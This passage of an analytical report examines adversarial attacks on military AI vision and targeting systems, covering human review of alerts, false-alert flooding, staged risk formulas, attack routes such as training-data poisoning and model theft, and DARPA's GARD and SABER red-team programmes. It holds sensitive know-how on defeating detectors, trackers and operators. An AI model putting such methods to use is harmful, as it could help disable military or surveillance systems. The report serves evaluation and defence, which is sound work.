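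Researchers disagree about how much such results reveal. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict how a machine will label an image made to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers. A slight bias between two near-identical pictures matters little for an operator with several seconds of video, who will still recognize a truck if they look at it.

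Even if an attack fools the model, the operator may notice that something is wrong. The *FlyTrap* team showed 200 Americans a video of a crowd on a dry day, in which one person held an umbrella. Of the viewers, 58% didn't notice the umbrella, 32.5% noticed it but paid little attention, and 9.5% paid special attention. The participants then compared the team's patterned umbrella with eight ordinary ones. Ten people chose it as the most suspicious, and three thought it might serve an illegal purpose.

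The team concluded that the other 95% did not find the umbrella suspicious, but it had asked participants only which one was the *most* suspicious. The participants were also members of the public looking at a crowd, not drone pilots, who might notice the tracking box shrinking onto the pattern.

Some digital patches are much harder to see. In a test described in *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared altered images with clean ones. They spotted an older kind of patch 94.5% of the time and a newer kind only 4.2% of the time. The test used images on a screen, not printed patterns.

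Making a pattern look natural can also weaken it. In *CNCA* (2024), people rated vehicle patterns for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5. The most natural pattern scored 4.79 and left the detector with an average precision of 0.606, while the most effective one scored 3.54 and reduced it to 0.449. The two least natural patterns were less effective than that one, so looking unnatural did not guarantee a strong attack.

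A conspicuous pattern can undermine a hiding attack, because an analyst watching the raw video may notice a truck covered in bright shapes. An analyst who sees only alerts won't notice it, since a successful hiding attack prevents the alert.

### A thousand alerts

Suppose a surveillance system produces 1,000 alerts a day, ten of them real. An analyst who spends 15 seconds on each alert finds a real target every 25 minutes on average. The table shows what happens if an attacker adds false alerts but the team can still check only 1,000 a day, chosen at random.

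| False alerts added | Share of alerts that are real | Time needed to check all | Real targets checked, on average | Chance of checking no real target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4.2 hours | 10 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 8.3 hours | 5 | 0.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.2% | 20.8 hours | 2 | 11% |
| 9,000 | 0.1% | 41.7 hours | 1 | 35% |

In this example, the detector still lists all ten real targets despite the attack, but the team may never reach them. Sorting the alerts by confidence could make this worse. If 1,000 false alerts had higher scores than the real ones, the team would spend the whole day on them and check no real targets.

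False alerts can also make people stop responding. In the "cry wolf" effect described in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, frequent false alarms reduce trust, and people respond more slowly and less often. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 hospital studies of alerts, 30 of which reported negative effects, including staff ignoring alarms. Shop staff responded to only 18% of 4,000 theft alarms, according to *A systematic review of tagging as a method to reduce theft*. An analyst who checked 18% of the original 1,000 alerts at random would see about two of the ten real targets.

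An attacker may gain more from making operators distrust the aid than from any single false target. The distrust could outlast the patterns that caused it. Designers might also respond by raising the confidence threshold, which would make it easier for attackers to hide real targets.

The effect does not always occur. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving experiments in which people followed warnings about equally often despite different false-alarm rates. Flooding a system with printed patterns may also be expensive, because a system that stores locations would raise one alert per pattern instead of thousands. Once analysts recognise a pattern, they can dismiss further copies quickly, though they might also dismiss a real launcher that carried it.

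### Recovering a lost target

An operator can easily correct some failures, such as by selecting a lost target again. In the truck example, the operator might need one second to notice the loss, two to find the truck and one to select it. The drone flies 80 metres in that time, which hardly matters with 400 metres to go.

Closer to the target, the operator has too little time to correct an error. The drone also needs about two seconds to shift its path by 10 metres, so the error has to appear at least six seconds before impact. That is 120 metres away at 20 metres per second, and 240 metres at 40. By the earlier estimate, a two-metre decal would start to work reliably only in the last three or four seconds, too late for a correction even over a perfect link.

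Jamming can remove the operator much earlier. If it cuts the link 300 metres from the truck, the drone flies the last 15 seconds alone. The operator has still chosen the target, and may already have ruled out a decoy. But the operator can no longer reselect the truck if the track jumps to another vehicle, or call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the truck.

### How much review remains in practice

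Little public information is available on current practice. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that the Maven Smart System brought information to senior US commanders in the 2026 war with Iran quickly enough for them to decide in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. In earlier work, 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, but a smaller staff also means fewer people who might notice a mistake.

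With more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a single team reviewing them one after another would have had at most 86 seconds for each, while 20 teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour. The number of reviewers is not public, and planners had probably studied many of the targets before the war began.

Similar uncertainty surrounds Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases for suspected combatants and does not depend on machine vision. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to approve each target. Kahn and colleagues consider this probably wrong and argue that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had agreed to accept. If so, commanders made a crucial decision before any operator saw a name. A commander who set the alert threshold for a vision system would also be making such a decision, because an operator who checks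 the alerts cannot recover the targets that fell below the threshold.

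## Measuring risk in whole military systems

An attack on the truck-hunting drone may have to get past the detector, the tracker and the operator before it changes what the drone does. The probability that it gets past all three is:

P(system) = P(D) × P(T | D) × P(O | D and T)

D means that the pattern fools the detector, T that the tracker fails to correct the error, and O that the operator fails to catch it. The vertical bar means "given that". The second factor therefore covers only trials in which the pattern has fooled the detector, and the third only those in which it has also got past the tracker.

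### Stage rates from separate tests

Suppose three teams each test a different stage on its own and find failure rates of 70%, 60% and 50%. Multiplying these rates gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. But the formula needs each later stage's failure rate in trials where the same pattern has already fooled the earlier stages, and the teams counted failures over all their trials. The product is correct if the stages fail independently. If they don't, the probability that all three fail could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

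In 100 approaches, the detector holds 30 times, the tracker 40 times and the operator 50 times. The attack succeeds only when all three fail, so it can succeed at most 50 times, which happens if the detector and tracker also fail in every approach where the operator fails. It could also never succeed, because 30, 40 and 50 add up to 120, which is enough for at least one stage to hold in each of the 100 approaches.

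Shared conditions usually raise the figure. In the table, half the approaches take place at dusk, when all three stages do worse, and the stages are independent within each half.

| | Detector fails | Tracker fails | Operator fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk | 90% | 90% | 80% | 65% |
| Daylight | 50% | 30% | 20% | 3% |
| Average | 70% | 60% | 50% | 34% |

The averages match the three teams' results, but the attack succeeds in 34% of approaches instead of 21%. An attacker who can choose the hour succeeds in 65% of them.

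Other links between stages lower the attack's success rate. Suppose half the trucks carry a bold pattern that fools the detector 90% of the time but that operators overlook only 20% of the time. The other half carry a subtle pattern that fools the detector 50% of the time and that operators overlook 80% of the time. If the tracker fails 60% of the time with either pattern, the average rates are again 70%, 60% and 50%, but the attack succeeds in 17% of approaches, compared with the 21% obtained by multiplying the averages.

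Testers can avoid the problem by running the complete system and recording what every stage did in each trial. If the pattern fools the detector in 70 of 100 trials, and the tracker fails in 42 of those and the operator in 21 of the 42, the system-level rate is 21% whether or not the stages are independent. But the operator's rate is then based on 42 trials instead of 100. A drone that steers itself also has to be tested in real or simulated flights, not on recorded video.

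An attack that must pass every stage succeeds at most as often as it fools the detector, because multiplying by the probabilities of passing the later stages can't raise the overall success rate. This limit applies to rates per trial, not to per-frame scores, which can be far lower than the system-level rate, as with the appearing attack on road signs.

### Other routes into the system

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) lists eight points at which someone could attack a military vision system, so an attacker doesn't have to start with a printed pattern. Nathaniel Bastian, a US Army lieutenant colonel, manages SABER, a DARPA programme to attack military systems in field exercises. The table groups most of the eight points by the part of the system that the attacker changes.

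| Part of the system | What the attacker changes | Would a test of the model alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Objects that the sensors observe | Yes, if the test includes such objects |
| Sensors and data feeds | The data that reaches the model | Only if the tester imitates the change |
| Training data | What the model learns | Only if the test includes the conditions that trigger the error |
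| Model | Its stored parameters | Only if the tester has the altered copy |
| Software that runs the model | The live data on its way through | No |

Bastian also lists probing a model to extract information about it or recreate its training data. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he said work on these risks had been "overly focused on the model".

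Testing a model can miss risks such as tampering with its training data. DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes an attacker who breaks into a data store and alters the images used to retrain a vehicle's model. The model could then do badly in one kind of terrain "while still performing well on test ranges", so a tester who used only the range would pass it.

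If the routes are independent and r₁, r₂ and so on are their success rates, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

Total risk = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

Each attack's success rate has to include the attacker's chance of getting access. Suppose the printed pattern succeeds 21% of the time. The attacker has a 20% chance of reaching the sensor feed and then an 80% chance of defeating the system, so an attack through the feed succeeds 16% of the time. For the training data, the chances are 5% and 90%, which gives 4.5%. The total risk is then about 37%, compared with 21% for the pattern alone and the 70% we would measure by testing only the detector. If an insider gives the attacker access to both the feed and the training data, the total rises to 98%.

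One attack route can also make another more effective. Suppose an attacker who doesn't know the model fools the detector 40% of the time, and one who has stolen it succeeds 70% of the time. If the tracker and operator are unchanged, the theft raises the system-level success rate from 12% to 21%, although stealing the model does no damage by itself. The gap between 40% and 70% is realistic, since the success rate of the stop-sign poster described earlier fell by about that much outdoors when researchers tried it on a detector it was not made for.

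### GARD

DARPA had already paid for tests that went beyond single photographs, as part of a programme to develop defences against attacks on machine learning. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) set out a four-year plan that began with still images and added video, audio, and images combined with depth or infrared data. The plan called physical attacks "of prime importance to real systems", but restricted the researchers to published attacks. GARD therefore measured defences against known methods and did not look for the worst attack on any particular system.

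DARPA's *GARD* lists the tools the programme produced, including a virtual test bed called Armory. Armory's *Scenarios* describes the tests. The tests of tracking and of combined sensors used scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. The testers digitally added a patch to a green rectangle in each scene, matching its lighting to the scene. A separate test used satellite images.

The results come from four sets of published Armory baselines. *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* tests a tracker that follows one pedestrian, and *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* tests one that follows several. *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* compares a detector that uses only a camera with one that also uses depth data. *So2Sat Multimodal Image Classification Baseline Evaluation* tests a classifier that combines satellite radar with optical images to identify types of land. The table shows the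 strongest attack in each test, with no defence applied.

| Test | Measure (1 is perfect) | No attack | Under attack | Test size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | Overlap with the true box | 0.52 | 0.15 | 20 |
| Several pedestrians | Detection accuracy | 0.49 | 0.18 | 20 |
| Several pedestrians | Association accuracy | 0.62 | 0.57 | 20 |
| Street view, camera | Mean average precision | 0.79 | 0.38 | 20 |
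| Street view, camera and depth | Mean average precision | 0.90 | 0.50 | 20 |
| Overhead view, camera | Mean average precision | 0.60 | 0.04 | 15 |
| Overhead view, camera and depth | Mean average precision | 0.58 | 0.19 | 15 |
| Satellite radar and optical | Share of correct labels | 0.58 | 0.00 | 1,000 |

In videos with several pedestrians, detection accuracy fell by 63%, but association accuracy, which measures how well the tracker links matching boxes over time, fell by only 8%. The tracker linked the boxes it received almost as well as before, but it did not make up for the missing ones. These figures are averages over whole videos, so they do not show how long any pedestrian went without a track.

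Depth data helped even though the testers altered both the depth channel and the camera image. In the overhead view, the detector with depth data kept about a third of its normal score, while the one without it kept about 7%. False objects rose from 0.8 to 15.8 per image with depth data, and from 3.6 to 54.1 without it. If an analyst spent 15 seconds checking each box, the 54 false ones would take more than 13 minutes per image.

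The satellite test is the most discouraging. The network processed the radar and optical data separately and combined them only in its last layer. A digital patch covering 5% of either input reduced its accuracy to zero. Radar and optical sensors have different natural errors, but that helps little if the network cannot ignore an altered input.

Some defences did more harm than good. When the testers compressed each video frame to blur out a weaker patch, the tracker's detection accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.34 even with no attack. The patch alone lowered it only to 0.39, and the patch and compression together lowered it to 0.24.

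GARD therefore provides useful evidence on trackers and combined sensors, but it tested them separately, with no operator and no vehicle that moved in response to the output. The patches in these tests were also digital. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) notes that GARD's seventh evaluation used only digitally composed patches, and describes recreating the 20 scenes to render the patches inside the simulator. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's chief AI office as the programme wound down.

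### SABER's field exercises

SABER's premise is that the operational security risks of battlefield AI are "unknown", as Bastian puts it. DARPA explains in the call for proposals that most earlier attacks relied on full access to the model and complete control of its input. An adversarial patch placed outdoors has to work despite glare, weather and a moving camera, and its maker may know nothing about the model.

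DARPA concludes that earlier research gives "a large upper bound" on how well such attacks work. This is reasonable for a printed pattern that has to fool every stage in turn, but too optimistic as a general claim. Per-frame scores understate some attacks on systems with memory, and DARPA's own list of attack routes includes several that the earlier research left out.

The programme has two nine-month exercises, one with a self-driving ground vehicle and one with a small helicopter-type drone. In each exercise, a "red team" attacks the system in four experiments of about a week each, held in the first, third, sixth and ninth months. The first experiment uses only existing techniques and provides a baseline.

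| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Cross terrain to a goal | Reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imager, satellite navigation, lidar, radar | Camera, possibly a thermal imager |
| Score | Average speed | Share of missions that succeed |

Both scores measure what the system does, which is a clear improvement on counting boxes. A false obstacle that makes the vehicle stop lowers its average speed even if the detector is right in 99% of frames. If the vehicle normally covers a six-kilometre course in 20 minutes and a false obstacle delays it by five, its average speed falls by 20%. But average speed misses some kinds of harm. If the vehicle fails to detect a rock and is wrecked 100 metres from the goal, its average speed up to that point is normal, so the testers need a separate rule for unfinished runs.

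The vehicle may run software from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme. A prospective bidder assumed so in a question published in DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), and DARPA neither confirmed nor corrected this in its reply. DARPA announced in January 2026 that RACER had completed its final tests, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026).

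The red team starts without passwords or a copy of the model and must gain access as part of the attack. DARPA also plans to vary how much the team knows, using white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" conditions. Comparing the same attack across these conditions would measure how much secrecy protects the system, which few of the civilian studies can do. The team must consider several sensors at once, and the exercises will also examine how easy the attacks are to notice.

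A person supervises the system during the exercises. DARPA describes this person as "on-the-loop", meaning that they can intervene but do not have to approve each action. The red team's score depends partly on this person's decisions, so SABER could supply the stage formula's third factor, which the road and drone studies lack.

The SABER programme's red team is allowed to break into a computer to alter the model's input, but not to take over the steering directly or attack the command network. SABER therefore measures the risk that comes through the AI components, and a commander would have to add the ordinary risks of hacking and jamming.

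### The effectiveness formula

SABER combines three quantities into one score for the red team:

Effectiveness = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If the vehicle averages 5 metres per second normally and 2 under attack, P is 0.4. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The three weights (θ) add up to 1. A higher score means a more effective red team, and the lowest possible score is 1.

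Including time and cost makes sense because an attack that takes a year and a laboratory is less of a threat than one a soldier can set up in an hour. But adding the three quantities lets an attack's low cost compensate for its lack of effect. The table compares two invented attacks.

| Attack | P | T | C | Score with equal weights | Score with 80% of the weight on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the vehicle, but is slow and costly | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 8.3 |
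| Has no effect, but is quick and cheap | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

If the weights are equal, the useless attack ranks first. DARPA can prevent this by giving P most of the weight, but it has not published the weights. It may also change them between the two exercises, in which case scores from the vehicle and drone exercises would not be comparable. It will decide how to scale time and cost only after the baseline experiments.

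The same weakness affects the programme's targets, which are increases of 10%, 20% and 40% over the baseline score. Suppose P, T and C all start at 0.8, with equal weights. The red team could reach the 40% target by cutting time and cost to about 0.46 while the vehicle drove as fast as before.

Bastian's version of the formula has two further problems. For the drone, he divides the mission failure rate under attack by the normal success rate. If a drone normally succeeds in 80% of missions and an attack makes it fail in 90%, P is 1.125, and a more damaging attack gets a lower score. The definition in the call for proposals avoids this, giving 0.1 / 0.8, or 0.125. Bastian also proposes using the inverse of the score to represent operational risk. This seems backwards, because the inverse gets smaller as attacks get quicker, cheaper and more damaging.

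DARPA says the formula is meant to show a range of trade-offs rather than a single best attack, and it may work well enough for managing a research programme. But an official deciding whether to field the vehicle would need to know the speed with and without the attack, the number of runs, and what the attacker knew, which the combined score does not show.

### Contracts and official guidance

The first known SABER contracts date from February 2026. BAE Systems received one worth $3.9 million (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). Lockheed Martin received one worth $4.7 million, according to the contract database BidPulsar (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million award to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

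HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026) gives the BAE contract's dates as 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. If the programme started on time and has kept to its planned 24-month schedule, the ground-vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. Three of the four vehicle experiments could have taken place by early December 2026, but no results were public by then.

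SABER is also meant to fill a gap in official procedure. The Pentagon's cyber security test guidebook has six phases, ending with testers acting as the enemy. For AI security, Bastian lists only three early phases, ending with "isolated vulnerability identification". He wrote in March 2025 that no defence organisation had proper guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams, and that the Pentagon had no range for tests combining cyber, physical and digital attacks. By his account, the United States had no established procedure for testing a complete system against adversarial inputs. He was presenting a new programme to potential bidders, so he had reason to stress the gap.

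DARPA expects organisations including the Pentagon's operational test office and US Cyber Command to take over SABER's methods. The test office matters more for making the methods routine, since that happens only when someone has to apply them before a system enters service.

### How many runs are enough?

Field trials are slow, so the numbers are small. If an attack fails in all n independent runs, the highest true success rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is:

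Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all without a successful attack | True success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An attack that defeats one drone in ten would still produce ten runs without a failure about 35% of the time. A week-long SABER experiment with eight flights a day would provide 56 flights, or 14 for each of the four levels of access. If none of those 14 failed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 19%. Splitting them equally between reconnaissance and strike missions would leave seven of each and raise the limit to 35%.

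Comparing results with and without an attack requires even more runs. Suppose a drone completes nine of ten missions normally and six of ten under attack. P is 0.67 (0.6/0.9), an apparently substantial effect. Yet if the attack did nothing and the 15 successes fell at random among the 20 missions, the normal flights would still have nine or more successes about 15% of the time.

The limits in the table also assume independent runs. Ten flights on one afternoon, past the same truck with the same pattern, share the light, the route and any printing faults. The commercial cars that missed an altered stop sign did so in all three runs, so repeating a run may add little information. A tester with 56 flights would often learn more by flying four times in each of 14 conditions than 56 times in one.

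Extra runs are easier to do in simulation, although the driving simulation described earlier still used only ten for each condition. Building the simulation can take the most work. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) points out that researchers who used more realistic driving platforms had to build their own systems and scenarios for each evaluation, and suggests extending a shared public benchmark to cover those platforms. Testers could use thousands of simulated runs to find the distances and lighting in which an attack works best, then do their few field runs under those conditions. The result would estimate the worst case, so they could not present it as the average risk.

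Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from the field runs. GARD released its test bed and baseline scores to the public, while participants in SABER's exercises need a security clearance and DARPA must approve anything they publish. This secrecy is reasonable because a pattern that stops a real military vehicle would be useful to an enemy. DARPA could release the speeds, mission results and numbers of runs without the patterns, but an enemy could use even a success rate to judge whether the vehicle was worth attacking.
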